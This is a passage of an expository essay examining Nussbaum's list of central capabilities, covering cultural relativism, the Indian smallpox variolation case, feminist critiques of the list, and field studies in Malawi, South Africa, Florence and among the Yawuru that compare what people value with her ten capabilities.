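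A more radical claim is that no value holds beyond the culture that accepts it. This threatens both the list's justification and its scope, because Nussbaum could then tell only some governments what they owe their citizens. But disagreement between cultures does not by itself prove the claim, just as rival explanations of thunder do not prove that all of them are wrong.

The remaining claim is that outsiders should not judge other cultures. Someone can follow this rule and still believe that the list is correct everywhere. In 1947, while the United Nations was preparing the Universal Declaration, the board of the American Anthropological Association warned against imposing one culture's standards on others, arguing that values are relative to the culture they come from. The warning made sense as a protest against colonial rule, but relativism cannot support it. If no value holds everywhere,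 then neither does respect for other cultures, and a conquering nation that has never valued such respect has no reason to adopt it. Nussbaum adds that many traditions are intolerant, so deferring to all of them does little for toleration. In 1999 the Association adopted a declaration in favour of human rights.

### The goddess of smallpox

Nussbaum opened her 1992 paper with scenes from academic conferences. In one, a French anthropologist regretted that the British had brought smallpox vaccination to India, because it had ended the worship of Sittala Devi, the goddess people prayed to for protection from the disease. Someone objected that it is better to live than to die. The anthropologist replied that Western medicine is based on oppositions, such as life against death and health against disease, and that this way of thinking keeps people from seeing how different Indian traditions are.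 An American economist at the same conference praised the way the same values governed home and work in a part of rural India, where menstruating women could enter neither the kitchen nor the room with the looms.

In a note, Nussbaum refers readers to a book edited by the anthropologist Frédérique Apffel Marglin and the economist Stephen Marglin. Apffel Marglin's case is better than the anecdote suggests. In *Smallpox in Two Systems of Knowledge* (1987), she regretted the loss of variolation, an older method of preventing smallpox. She did not mourn the cult of the goddess Sitala (her spelling), which she thought was thriving. Tens of thousands of people attended an annual festival for the goddess in an industrial suburb of Calcutta.

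A variolator pricked a healthy person's skin with a needle carrying matter from a smallpox pustule, and recited the worship of the goddess as he worked. The patient usually had a mild case and was then immune. According to Apffel Marglin, 1 to 3 percent of patients died, whereas epidemics killed between a sixth and a half of those who caught the disease naturally. The Association for Asian Studies gives similar death rates of 1 to 2 percent for variolation and 30 percent for natural infection. An 1850 survey found that 81 percent of Bengali villagers had undergone variolation.

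The colonial government banned variolation in 1865 and made vaccination compulsory in several provinces. Vaccination killed only about one person in 1,000, and vaccinated people could not infect others, as newly variolated people could. But the vaccine spoiled in the heat, so Apffel Marglin doubts that it protected Indians any better than variolation at the time. When people refused it in Sitala's name, officials called them superstitious. She thinks they were resisting the government. Indians had readily taken up variolation, which may have come from the Arab world, and had made it part of Sitala's worship.

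Events after independence support her. She quotes an account of a night raid in which doctors and police overpowered Mohan Singh, a leader of the Ho people, and vaccinated his whole family by force. Stanley Foster, who worked on the later eradication campaign, told her that resistance disappeared when the campaign hired local inoculators. The India Forum's *Past and Present* also describes a group of pilgrims who agreed to vaccination after officials won over their religious head. More than 1,000 of them then volunteered to help, some as vaccinators.

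None of this counts against having health on a universal list. The villagers wanted protection from smallpox as much as the doctors did, and most of them had accepted a small risk of death to get it. The colonial government went wrong by banning a method that worked, and the men who held Mohan Singh down violated his bodily integrity, which is also on the list.

But Apffel Marglin also made the argument that Nussbaum found objectionable. She thought that doctors who see disease as an enemy to be destroyed come to see the people who carry it as targets, and that societies that deny death turn their fear of it into violence. The goddess Sitala is both the illness and its cure, and families addressed a patient as Sitala. Such rituals may well help people face death. But Apffel Marglin judged variolation by the number of lives it saved, so she too treated life as better than death. She could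 consistently add that people should accept death when it comes, since the list requires only that they not die early.

She was less cautious about vaccination itself. She took seriously the then-debated hypothesis that the eradication campaign had set off the AIDS epidemic by activating a dormant virus. Genetic studies later showed that the virus was spreading in central Africa by about the 1920s, decades before the campaign.

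### Are old customs worth keeping?

Few defenders of tradition would question the value of life. *In Defense of Universal Values*, a chapter of Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development*, answers two objections that are more common, which she calls the argument from culture and the argument from the good of diversity.

According to the argument from culture, the norms of modesty, deference and self-sacrifice that Indian traditions hold up to women may support good lives, and Western women should not assume otherwise, given their own divorces and exhausting careers. Nussbaum replies that Indian women have long disputed these norms themselves. She opens the chapter with a line from Rabindranath Tagore's story "Letter from a Wife", whose heroine leaves her husband's family and discovers herself as "a free human mind". Nussbaum also asks why people should follow local ideas when they could follow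 the best ones they can find. Christianity began as a small sect in western Asia, and Karl Marx developed his ideas in the British Library, yet both sets of ideas changed countries far away.

Even if Tagore's heroine speaks only for a small educated minority, as a traditionalist could answer, the list leaves the majority free to live by the old norms, just as it leaves women free to choose seclusion. If he fears the custom will not survive once women are free to leave it, he is asking some women to give up their freedom for the sake of others, and the age of the custom does not justify that.

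According to the argument from diversity, the world may lose something when a way of life disappears, as most people think it does when a language dies. Nussbaum replies that customs, unlike languages, often hurt people. People can want to save Breton without wanting to save domestic violence, however old it is. To decide which customs are worth keeping, they need some standard that is not itself just a custom. She also thinks that much of the worry that cultures are becoming alike is about the spread of consumer culture, which her list does not promote.

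This is a good answer about harmful customs, but policies that the list supports can also damage harmless customs. Breton declined partly because French state schools taught in French and punished children for speaking Breton. Nussbaum wants every child to have an adequate education, and a government can provide one cheaply by teaching everyone in the national language. Schools could teach in both languages, but a government that only checks whether children can read may see no reason to pay for this.

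### Disagreement within cultures

Sen doubts that a culture has a single set of values for outsiders to respect. In the 1990s, Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and other Asian leaders argued that Asians care more about order and less about individual freedom than Westerners do. Sen answered with the example of Akbar, the Muslim emperor who ruled much of India from 1556 to 1605. Akbar invited Hindus, Christians, Jains and others to debate with Muslims at his court, and declared that people should be free to practise any religion they chose. In 1600, during Akbar's reign, the authorities in Rome burned the philosopher Giordano Bruno for heresy.

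Sen also cites Nelson Mandela's memories of meetings he watched as a boy at the home of the regent who raised him. Any man could speak, whatever his rank, and the regent listened as speakers criticised him. Mandela called this democracy in its purest form, and he had seen it in an African village before he studied any Western constitution.

One good example is enough to refute the claim that toleration or public debate is foreign to a culture, and it weakens the authority of a politician who claims to speak for all of Asia. But such examples cannot show that most people shared these values. Akbar was an absolute ruler who could impose toleration by decree, and his great-grandson Aurangzeb brought back the tax on non-Muslims that Akbar had abolished. The examples also support only part of the list. Mandela himself noted that women at the regent's court were second-class citizens.

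The examples also cannot show that toleration is right, because someone who prefers hierarchy can find ancestors who agreed with him in India, Africa or Europe. Sen therefore needs a separate argument for freedom, and part of it concerns what respect for a tradition requires. He gives the case of an immigrant who may want to keep her ancestral way of life. There are strong reasons to leave her free to do so, but they are not reasons for her to keep it if she doesn't want to. This argument assumes that the choice belongs to her and not to her community, which some critics dispute.

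### Is the list too individualist?

Nussbaum includes affiliation in her list and discusses care at length, so she is hard to fault for forgetting how much people depend on one another, a criticism some make of capability theorists. Gasper (2003), in *Nussbaum's Capabilities Approach in Perspective*, credits her with adopting communitarian insights without becoming a relativist. He also thinks she asked governments to promote a less individualistic ethic once she had limited the list to core priorities.

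The sociologist Peter Evans made a more specific criticism of Sen in 2002. He argued that poor people can rarely win the freedoms they value alone, and need unions, village councils and women's groups. For example, a thousand women who sew at home might make a trader pay more by refusing to work for him, which one woman could not do by herself. Evans called such powers collective capabilities. In 2005 the economist Frances Stewart added that groups also shape what their members want and how they see themselves. She did not assume this influence was always good, since groups can also lead their members into violence.

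Sen replied to Evans that most of these are individual capabilities that depend on society. The women need a union to get better pay, but each then has more money and choice. He kept the term "collective capability" for powers that no individual has, such as a nuclear state's power to destroy humanity. This distinction is neat, but it fits some goods badly. At Puri, in eastern India, crowds of pilgrims pull the temple gods through the streets on huge chariots. Each pilgrim may enjoy the festival, but they value something they do together, and nobody could have a share of it alone.

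Nussbaum can make room for a festival by protecting the institutions that people need for affiliation. For her, though, the festival matters because of what it gives to the people who take part. Writers in some traditions, including ubuntu and Māori thought, question whether a person can be separated from a community in this way.

D'Amato (2017), in *Human Capabilities and Collectivist Justice*, proposes a more thorough change. He keeps capability as a measure of justice but drops the commitment to liberal democracy, which he considers provincial despite its claim to be universal. He argues that aid workers should help a group gain the capabilities it has chosen for itself, without requiring individual freedom, democratic decisions or an equal say for everyone. D'Amato calls this ethic "non-liberal (but not illiberal)", but he accepts that the resulting arrangements may be illiberal.

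Suppose the male elders of a village ask an aid agency to dig a well near their pastures. The women, who fetch the water, would prefer one near the houses, but custom gives them no say. On D'Amato's view, the women's exclusion is not in itself a reason for the agency to refuse. This view has some merit, because the villagers cannot vote the agency out. If it insists on a democratic meeting, they may hold one just to get the money, or refuse and go without the well.

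These are good reasons for an outsider to be careful, but they do not show that the elders have treated the women fairly. D'Amato also defends a moderate relativism about ethics, but aid workers can act carefully without accepting it. The rule that outsiders should respect every group's decisions is itself meant to hold across cultures. It is also unclear which group's decisions count. The women of the village are a group too, and letting the elders speak for everyone because that is the custom would settle the dispute in the elders' favour from the start.

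In *Feminism and International Development*, the introduction to the same book, Nussbaum argues that societies should pursue the capabilities for every person, treating each as an end rather than as a mere tool for the ends of others. She thinks families have too often valued women as mothers, carers and workers for the household, and valued daughters little because they would leave when they married. In the 1990s India had 92.7 women for every 100 men, compared with 102.2 in sub-Saharan Africa. At the sub-Saharan ratio, India would have had 36.7 million more women. Nussbaum attributes much of the gap to girls and women getting less food and medical care, which could happen even in a family that was prospering.

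This is a strong case for counting people one by one, but it does not show that they should hold everything separately. In 1887 the United States began to divide tribal land into private plots for Native Americans, partly because reformers believed that owning property would make them independent. By 1934 Native Americans had lost about 90 million of their 138 million acres. Nussbaum's list does not require such a policy, because people can have equal rights in land they own together. But an official who only counted how many people held property in their own names could have reported success while the tribes lost most of their land.

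Her principle and D'Amato's conflict more sharply when a group's own rules disadvantage some of its members. The Santa Clara Pueblo, a Native American nation in New Mexico, accepted the children of men who married outsiders as members, but not the children of women who did. Julia Martinez, whose children had grown up there, challenged the rule, and in 1978 the United States Supreme Court ruled that federal courts could not hear her case. By Nussbaum's standard the rule was unjust, but the Pueblo had good reason to want to keep federal judges out after what the government had done to tribal land. In 2012 its members voted to change the rule. A collectivist could call this self-determination at its best, but the vote came 34 years after the court's decision, and the excluded children could not take part.

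## What do feminist critics object to?

Nussbaum's feminist critics mostly share her aim of ending women's subordination, and few would defend a rule like the Pueblo's. They object to how she drew up the list, to some of its contents, or to what governments, aid agencies and campaigners might do with it. A better procedure for writing the list would address many complaints about its authorship and some about its contents, but hardly any about its political use.

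Nussbaum thinks feminists need norms that hold everywhere because the obvious alternatives, local custom and women's own stated wishes, both tend to reflect men's power. She illustrates this with two Indian women she met in the 1990s. Vasanti, the SEWA borrower, had left a violent husband. Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for about 45 years. She carried 500 to 700 a day, twenty at a time on a plank balanced on her head, and never earned more than five rupees a day. Men did this work for a while and then moved on to moulding bricks or loading the kiln, lighter work that paid up to twice as much. Employers never let women learn those jobs.

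Custom also harmed Jayamma in old age. After her husband died, officials refused her a widow's pension because she had able-bodied sons, though Kerala gave pensions to widows with able-bodied daughters. The rule followed the custom of expecting sons to support their mothers, but Nussbaum reports that daughters in Kerala frequently do so and sons frequently don't. Jayamma's sons refused. She had followed the same custom by educating only her sons, so the daughters who were willing to help her had few skills for earning money. A government that deferred to local ideas about the family would have left her with nothing.

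Stated wishes can mislead in a similar way. Vasanti put up with her husband's violence for years because she thought abuse, though painful and bad, was part of a woman's lot. In *Liberalism, Development, and Gender*, Nussbaum cites Sen's work on women who adopt an image of the proper woman and then say they would rather not have more education. She takes this as a flaw in preference-based measures, not as a reason to educate fewer women.

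### Had these women adapted?

Many feminists are uneasy with the idea of adaptive preferences because it lets an outsider dismiss what a poor woman says about her own life. In *Saving Amina*, Jaggar (2005) recalls Chandra Mohanty's complaint that Western feminists portray "the average Third World woman" as ignorant, tradition-bound and victimized, and themselves as educated and free to make their own decisions.

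Nussbaum's own account suggests that Jayamma, at least, had not adapted very much. Jayamma felt she had a bad deal but saw no way to change it. She was making the best of poor options, and stayed at the kiln because the work was regular and she could bring her children. Vasanti also knew the beatings were bad, but she had to depend on her brothers to leave.

Baber (2017) uses this difference in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* to defend preference-based measures of well-being. A woman who chooses the best option she has may still prefer one she was never offered, so a utilitarian can explain why she is badly off without claiming that her desires are distorted. This is a good answer for cases like Jayamma's. But it requires economists to find out what people would choose if they had better options, and a survey of how satisfied they are now won't reveal that.

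The philosopher Uma Narayan wrote in 2002 about women in Delhi who veiled. They found the veil a burden in some ways, but it also gave them respectability in their community. Narayan thought that outsiders tend to see such women as either prisoners or dupes of patriarchy and overlook how they bargain with it.

Serene Khader, an American philosopher, tried to keep the idea of adaptive preferences without the insult. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she called a preference inappropriately adaptive if it meets three conditions:

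1. It conflicts with the person's basic flourishing.
2. She formed it in conditions that were bad for her flourishing.
3. She would probably give it up if her conditions improved and she had a chance to reflect on it.

Because of the third condition, nobody can identify such a preference from a woman's circumstances alone. Aid workers have to talk with her and see what happens when she has other options. SEWA's experience with literacy illustrates this. Nussbaum found that Vasanti, who could not read, did not seem to want schooling, and thought this unsurprising because Vasanti did not see how it would give her a better life. Many SEWA members learned to read quickly once they saw other women use literacy as bank tellers and union organisers. By Khader's standard, their earlier lack of interest was adaptive. If a woman has tried such options and still prefers to stay at home, her preference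 is not adaptive by this standard.

Khader also argued that the same person can have both adaptive and sound preferences. A woman may think she should eat less than her husband and still judge shrewdly whom to trust with her savings, so her belief about food gives an aid worker no reason to ignore her judgment about money. But the first condition requires some account of flourishing. Terlazzo found the same requirement in Nussbaum's theory, where it conflicts with political liberalism. Khader openly accepts the requirement. She relies on a vague conception of flourishing that people in many cultures could endorse, and expects aid workers to discuss with the women concerned what it means in their lives. Her account therefore still needs someone to write something like a list of what flourishing involves.

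### Whose voices shaped the list?

In *Poverty, Well‐Being, and Gender* (2003), Susan Moller Okin, a political philosopher known for her work on justice within the family, asked whose voices had shaped Nussbaum's list and how far Vasanti and Jayamma supported it. She thought the list owed more to the outlook of a highly educated Western woman than to theirs, and she preferred research that let poor people describe their own lives, such as the World Bank's *Voices of the Poor*. Okin was not a relativist, and she had earlier shared Nussbaum's worry that women who have internalised their oppression may defend it.

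The dates support Okin. Nussbaum published the first versions of the list in the early 1990s, several years before she wrote about either woman, so the list can't have come from their lives. Their lives could still confirm it, and the table compares some of its items with what Nussbaum reports about the two women.

| Central capability | What Nussbaum reports about the two women |
|---|---|
| Bodily integrity | Vasanti left a violent husband and now helps other women report violence to the police |
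| Control over one's environment | Both want money and property in their own names |
| Thought, including education | Both lacked schooling, and Vasanti did not seem to want it |
| Affiliation | Vasanti found a sense of community in SEWA; Jayamma was furious when her daughter married a man of lower caste |
| Other species | Nothing |
| Play | Nothing |

The two women's stories strongly support the items on violence, work and property, but give little or no support to several others. Two cases could hardly confirm a universal list anyway, and Nussbaum says her book is not a record of sustained empirical research.

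Nussbaum answered Okin in *On Hearing Women's Voices* (2004), pointing out that she had tried to include references to leading Indian feminist scholar-activists so that readers would hear them too. She later added that her case for the list also rests on abstract ideas, such as human dignity, and that she defends capabilities Vasanti might not have defended. This is a fair answer if Okin's complaint is that the list did not come from poor women, since a claim can be sound whoever makes it. But it also means Nussbaum can't use the two women's stories as evidence that poor women accept the whole list.

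Nussbaum calls herself "doubly an outsider" in India, as a foreigner and as a middle-class person, and thinks this can sometimes help. Working-class families in India welcomed her warmly, and she doubts she would get the same welcome in the poor Black neighbourhood a block from her office in Chicago. Discussions in India also led her to revise the list to give more emphasis to bodily integrity. Gasper had complained in 1997 that her early writing had a "top-table" style that might antagonise people. In *Logos, Pathos and Ethos in Martha C. Nussbaum's Capabilities Approach*, Gasper (2014) found much less of this in her later books, after her regular visits to India and her turn to political liberalism.

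A researcher could go further than Nussbaum did by asking many women open questions before writing any list, which would meet most of Okin's objection. But someone would still have to decide which answers to set aside, such as Jayamma's about caste. Nussbaum's list forbids caste discrimination, and a list that simply recorded what poor women say might have to allow it.

### Who decides which judgements count?

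The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* describes two methods Nussbaum uses in *Women and Human Development* to decide which capabilities are central. Her main method is reflective equilibrium, which relies on firm moral judgements, such as that rape damages human dignity. In her secondary method, she considers what people want, but counts only "informed" desires, which people form when others treat them with dignity and as equals.

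Jaggar (2006), in *Reasoning about well-being*, argued that both methods give the philosopher the final say. If a village woman says that a daughter should marry whomever her father chooses, Nussbaum can dismiss this as a mistaken judgement or an uninformed desire. But if an American professor says that everyone is entitled to creative self-expression, nobody asks how the professor came to hold this view, because it matches the list. Jaggar called the methods neo-colonial because powerful people assess the moral worth of what others say, and illiberal because views that conflict with the list are never properly considered. If the list omits something important, the people who could point this out may be the ones whose views are dismissed.

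Nussbaum wants judgements from people with varied experience who have tested their views against rival ones, a standard that a sheltered academic could fail. Jaggar objects that nothing in Nussbaum's method ensures that the judgements come from people who meet this standard. Nussbaum changed little on her list of capabilities between 2000 and 2011. For example, she removed a reference to searching for the ultimate meaning of life and added meaningful relationships at work. This stability does not show that the list survived every serious criticism, though it may have, because Nussbaum was also the judge of those criticisms.

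Jaggar wanted to keep capabilities but suggested that discourse ethics might justify them better. Discourse ethics, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's theory, holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a free and equal discussion. The philosopher Chad Kleist worked out Jaggar's suggestion in detail. He took three standards for a global ethic from her critique, including that a theory must be open to revision and that its defenders must be self-critical. He agreed that Nussbaum's methods fail these standards, and argued that dialogue under suitable conditions could meet them. He saw a further advantage in dialogue, because people who discuss what they owe one another practise practical reason and affiliation, and so gain two of the central capabilities while justifying the list.

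SEWA's training, which Kleist used as his example, both supports his proposal and raises a difficulty for it. On the first day of a typical course for future union and bank leaders, each woman has to look straight at the group leader and say her own name. This takes most of the day, because many of the women have learned that modesty forbids it, but by the end they can all do it. They gained a capability through the training, as Kleist would expect. But, as in the regress argument against Sen, they needed that capability before the discussion began, and the trainers had already decided that women should be able to speak up. Kleist's method therefore starts from a commitment to equality that some participants may not share, much as Nussbaum's does. It still improves on hers, because the philosopher can lose the argument in a real discussion.

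In *Who Secures Women's Capabilities in Martha Nussbaum's Quest for Social Justice?*, Basu objected that Nussbaum neglects the groups in which citizens deliberate. Basu wondered whether Nussbaum says little about how citizens should deliberate because they might question her list of capabilities or rank its items, but did not think she wants to avoid deliberation. Members of women's movements argue about whether violence, poverty or reproductive freedom should come first, and their priorities can change as they work together. For example, Indian women who joined peasant campaigns for land went on to challenge men's drinking and domestic violence.

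### Are its contents too Western?

Some items on the list, most obviously play, look like the concerns of comfortable people. Basu describes Indian women who fought for it. In early 2009, members of a right-wing Hindu group attacked women who were drinking and dancing in a bar in Mangalore. Other women formed a "Consortium of Pub-Going, Loose, and Forward Women" and asked supporters to send pink underwear to the group's office for Valentine's Day. By Basu's account, 47,738 pairs arrived. When opponents called them westernised, the women answered that women everywhere have a right to express themselves. The campaign shows that the wish for play is not foreign to Indian women, but women who go to bars are not typical of India, so it does not prove that Jayamma would have put play on a list.

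Other critics find the approach too liberal. In *Feminism as Liberalism*, Higgins (2010) endorses the feminist argument that private power, in families or religious institutions, threatens women's freedom at least as much as the state does. Nussbaum largely agrees. Her list covers domestic violence, and she criticised Rawls for partly shielding the family from the demands of justice. In *Creating Collective Capabilities*, Tripp (2010) considers the strengths and limits of an individual approach in countries that treat women's advancement as a collective matter. This objection is harder for Nussbaum to accommodate, because she insists on counting each person separately.

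Khader develops the most systematic alternative in *Decolonizing Universalism* (2019). She agrees with Nussbaum that some feminist norms hold everywhere, but argues that Western feminists have added ideals that feminism does not need. Following the American writer bell hooks, she defines feminism as opposition to sexist oppression. On this definition, a feminist need not think that women should be economically independent of their families, that they should free themselves from tradition, or that societies should abolish separate roles for men and women. She may support any of these changes where it reduces oppression, but they can also make things worse. For instance, a programme that gets women into paid work may leave them doing all the housework as well. Khader wants feminists to ask what would improve women's position where they are now, instead of measuring every society against a Western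 ideal.

Khader's position would leave most of bodily health and bodily integrity on Nussbaum's list. Individual property would be more doubtful where women have secure rights in land that a family or village holds jointly. Practical reason would need rewording so that a woman could criticise injustice from within her religion without distancing herself from it. The position still needs some standard of advantage and disadvantage, because nobody can recognise oppression without knowing which losses matter. It therefore supports a shorter, less liberal list more than it supports having no list.

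A fair discussion among women from many countries could decide whether play or individual property belongs on the list. It would be less able to settle the dispute about individualism, because its organisers would first have to choose whether women speak for themselves or through their communities.

### Is local culture to blame?

The Nigerian philosopher Nkiru Nzegwu questions the assumption that tradition is what holds women back. In a 1995 chapter on the Igbo of southeastern Nigeria, she argued that development programmes should build on women's own organisations. Before colonial rule, Igbo women had assemblies that ran their affairs and could punish men who mistreated them. The British ruled through appointed chiefs, almost all men, and largely ignored the women's institutions. In 1929 tens of thousands of women rose up against the chiefs and a tax they feared would be imposed on women,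 and colonial forces shot and killed about fifty of them.

Charusheela (2009), in *Social analysis and the capabilities approach*, argues that Nussbaum misreads a critique by Nzegwu, and traces the misreading to Nussbaum's account of how societies work. She argues that this account makes Nussbaum's universalism ethnocentric. Postcolonial theorists accuse such universalisms of legitimating structural power, and the Igbo case shows how that could happen. An official who assumes that tradition silences Igbo women may try to help them by strengthening the modern state. Doing so gives more power to institutions descended from the ones that silenced the women, while the official believes she is applying a universal norm.

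Nussbaum replies to postcolonial critics that giving up universalism leads to relativism. That reply doesn't answer Charusheela's objection, because people can agree that women everywhere should have a say in politics and still disagree about what took it away from them. Better dialogue may not solve the problem. Nussbaum already relies on conversations across cultures, and if Charusheela is right, Nussbaum's assumptions led her to misunderstand one of them.

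In *Saving Amina*, Jaggar makes a similar charge against both Nussbaum and Okin. She thinks their work encourages Western readers to believe that local traditions are a major, perhaps the main, cause of women's suffering in poor countries, that the West has no part in these traditions, and that Western culture treats women better. She blames much of these women's poverty on global economic policies that Western governments promoted, which she says have enriched elites and hurt people who were already poor. Jaggar doubts that either philosopher would accept the three beliefs in this simple form, but she objects to what their work emphasises.

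Nussbaum's own evidence counts against all three. Vasanti had no children to support her later because her husband had a vasectomy in return for a local government payment, which he spent on drink. Jayamma had no union because the law treated brick kilns as a cottage industry. India's courts could order a wife to return to her husband under a Victorian rule, and when a lower court struck it down as unconstitutional, the Supreme Court restored it. Nussbaum also cites a United Nations finding that no country treats its women as well as its men. She does not ignore these causes, but a reader who remembers only her attacks on custom could easily overlook them.

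The list does not specify who is to blame for a deprivation, so anyone may use it to criticise a trade agreement as well as a village council. This also makes it easy to misuse. Basu notes that the American government justified military policies towards Afghanistan on feminist grounds, and that many feminists distrust universal norms for this reason. Nussbaum's restrictions on intervention would rule out most such wars, but a government seeking to justify one can quote the list and ignore the restrictions.

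Basu also thinks that Nussbaum relies too much on states and non-governmental organisations to secure capabilities, and too little on women's movements. She cites a study of 36 countries by Laurel Weldon, who found that strong, independent women's movements did more than anything else to make governments respond to violence against women. Government offices for women achieved little without such a movement. SEWA had limits too. It stayed silent when mobs attacked Muslims in Gujarat in 2002, because it did not want to endanger its members. That may have been prudent, but it left Muslim women without a powerful ally.

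Jaggar's title refers to Amina Lawal, a divorced Nigerian woman whom an Islamic court sentenced to death by stoning for adultery in 2002, after she had a baby outside marriage. Many thousands of people signed an electronic petition to save her. In May 2003 two Nigerian human rights organisations that supported Lawal asked the petitioners to stop. They explained that the petition was wrong about her execution being imminent and was putting her in more danger. Her Nigerian lawyers argued her appeal under Islamic law, and that September an Islamic appeal court overturned her conviction. The petitioners needed to ask the people defending her what would help. A better way of choosing universal norms would not have prevented their mistake, because they and the Nigerian organisations already agreed that nobody should stone her.

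## What do people list when they are asked?

Okin wanted researchers to let poor people describe their own lives, and some have done so. Most of these researchers ask what makes a life good, whereas Nussbaum asks what every society owes its members. The answers people give can therefore show that they value the things on her list, but not that they regard them as entitlements.

The largest project of this kind is the one Okin recommended, the World Bank's *Voices of the Poor* (2000). Deepa Narayan and her colleagues combined earlier poverty studies with new group discussions and interviews, which together involved more than 60,000 poor people in about 60 countries. People said that to live well they needed enough food and work, good health, safety, good relations with family and neighbours, peace of mind, and freedom to choose and act. Many also wanted to be able to bring up their children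 and see them married, and some included religious observance. *What is a good life?* (Greco, Skordis-Worrall and colleagues, 2015) calls it the only study on this scale, across countries and cultures, to rely on the active participation of poor and marginalised people. But a summary of so many conversations leaves out most of the reasons people gave, which smaller studies report in more detail.

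### What people said

In late 2009 Greco and colleagues held 15 group discussions with 129 women in Mchinji, a district of Malawi where most people live by subsistence farming. They picked the women at random from those who had given birth in the previous year. A moderator asked each group what "a good life" meant, what made life good or bad, and which opportunities, freedoms and choices they valued. The researchers stopped when they were hearing the same themes again. They sorted the answers into 26 items under six headings: physical strength, inner wellbeing, household wellbeing, community relations, economic security and happiness.

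The women usually began with basic needs such as food, health and money, but went on to peace of mind, respect, control over their own decisions and freedom from domestic violence. Their reasons were often practical. They wanted strong bodies so they could farm, and one woman valued respect "because one gets help". Another, talking about violent husbands, said that "everybody deserves to be respected", which is close to Nussbaum's reason.

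In South Africa in 1998, David Clark's interviewers questioned 157 people, chosen at random, in a new township near Cape Town and the isolated village of Murraysburg. *Concepts and Perceptions of Human Well-being* (Clark, 2003) concluded that most people shared a vision of development that was "not fundamentally at odds" with most of the capabilities Nussbaum and Sen propose. *Sen's Capability Approach and the Many Spaces of Human Well-being* (Clark, 2005) reported that they also valued many things philosophers tend to leave out, including watching sport, drinking Coca-Cola, and having good clothes to look smart, attract the opposite sex or gain status. Nearly everyone would rather have had a car than a bicycle, which Sen often uses to explain capabilities. Most said they could travel further in a car, and a teenager added that cars "look better".

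Sabina Alkire studied three Oxfam projects in Pakistan, which taught women to read or helped people raise goats or grow roses. She asked participants which changes in their lives they valued. Her examples in *Valuing Freedoms* include friendship, knowledge of foreign groups, being able to buy milk and shoes, and the scent of roses. An economist who compared only the projects' costs with the income they produced would have counted the milk and shoes but missed the rest. Alkire's method works well for judging a project, but it leaves out things people value that the project did not affect.

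The Yawuru, the traditional owners of the land around Broome in Western Australia, believe that a good life requires *mabu liyan*, or good *liyan*. *Liyan* is an inner sense of wellbeing that depends on a person's relations with family, community and "country", the land and sea to which the Yawuru have ancestral ties. One young man said, "it's not just about you". The Bankwest Curtin Economics Centre's *Community Wellbeing from the Ground Up* (2016) describes how Mandy Yap, a researcher, and Eunice Yu, a Yawuru woman, turned this idea into a survey. They interviewed people about *liyan*, asked focus groups to choose indicators, and took the results back to the community for correction. In 2015 they surveyed 156 Yawuru adults about family, community, culture and country, self-determination, health, living standards and feelings about life.

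Children have also drawn up a list. *Children Conceptualizing their Capabilities* (Biggeri, Libanora and colleagues, 2006) reports interviews with 104 of the roughly 200 young people who attended a congress on child labour in Florence in May 2004. The interviewees were aged 11 to 17, and more than half had worked. The first question was, "What are the most important opportunities a child should have during her/his life?" This is closer to Nussbaum's question than a question about a good life would be, because it concerns what every child should have. Almost nine in ten named education, and nearly half named love and care.

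### How the answers compare with Nussbaum's ten

The table compares three of these groups' answers with the central capabilities. The last row gives answers that have no clear place on Nussbaum's list.

| Central capability | Women in Malawi | Children in Florence | Yawuru adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Life | Not named separately | Life, combined with health | Not named separately |
| 2. Bodily health | Enough food; avoiding disease; spacing births; a decent house | Physical health; shelter | Health; a basic standard of living |
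| 3. Bodily integrity | Freedom from domestic violence; safety in the village | Safety from violence; moving about | Safety |
| 4. Senses, imagination and thought | Knowledge; education for their children | Education | Language and cultural knowledge |
| 5. Emotions | Peace of mind | Love and care; mental wellbeing | Good *liyan* |
| 6. Practical reason | Control over personal matters | Deciding how to use one's time | A sense of control over one's life |
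| 7. Affiliation | Respect; joining groups; freedom from discrimination | Social relations; respect | Family; community; respect |
| 8. Other species | Nothing | Nothing | Taking care of country |
| 9. Play | Time to rest and have fun, though only in passing | Leisure | Fishing and hunting, in part |
| 10. Control over one's environment | Control over money; owning assets | Taking part in public life | A say over land and sea |
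| Outside the ten | Good conduct; caring for a husband; happiness | Freedom from exploitation | Ties to ancestral country |

All three groups named health, safety, some kind of learning, and good relations with other people. Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit got a similar result in richer countries. For their book *Disadvantage* (2007), they interviewed about a hundred people in Britain and Israel, many of whom worked in social services, and showed them Nussbaum's categories along with some additions. The six that came out as most important were life, bodily health, bodily integrity, thought, affiliation, and control over one's environment.

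Life is missing from two of the lists, although the women in Malawi surely wanted to stay alive. People often don't mention what they take for granted. Clark and Qizilbash, in *Core Poverty and Extreme Vulnerability in South Africa*, made a similar point about an earlier survey that asked South African households what they needed most. They thought such a question produces a "wish list" and under-reports needs people have already met. An item's absence from a list is therefore weak evidence that people do not value it.

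All three lists include one part of practical reason, the ability to make one's own decisions. The women in Malawi, for example, wanted to be able to visit relatives without a husband's permission. None of the lists includes critical reflection on how to live, the part of this capability that traditional communities are most likely to reject.

The groups also differed in how much they mentioned political participation. The Malawian women never brought up political ties, and only 13 percent of the children named participation or access to information. The Yawuru put much more emphasis on having a say over their land. They had won legal recognition of their ownership in 2006, after 12 years of mediation and litigation, and had since negotiated an agreement with the state government. People may be more likely to mention political control when they have recently fought for it, but three groups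 are too few to tell.

The children's answers suggest that play matters to poor people as well as comfortable ones. When the interviewers asked for the three most important opportunities, 38 percent of delegates from developing countries included leisure, compared with 8 percent of those from developed countries. Many of the delegates had been child labourers and knew what it was like to have no time to play. The numbers are small, about 21 children and 4, and adults might answer differently. But one woman in Malawi complained of doing casual labour without "some time to have fun", and many of Clark's respondents valued sport for pleasure.

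People named other species less often than any other item. When the women in Malawi talked about animals, they meant livestock they could sell if they ran out of money. The Yawuru are the exception. One described how the blood cockles people used to gather had disappeared, and said, "our liyan no good when we see that". But the Yawuru care about the cockles as part of their own country and way of life, so this only partly supports a general capability to live with concern for nature.

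Some of what people added fits Nussbaum's list fairly easily. She includes property and the right to seek work, although poor people often name money itself and she treats income as a means. *A more equitable approach to economic evaluation* (2024), a study in Tanzania and Malawi, includes faith and spirituality among the attributes of a good life, along with health and making decisions without unwanted interference. Religious practice is harder to fit into Nussbaum's list because she protects the freedom to worship, while a believer may think that a person who could worship but never does lives badly.

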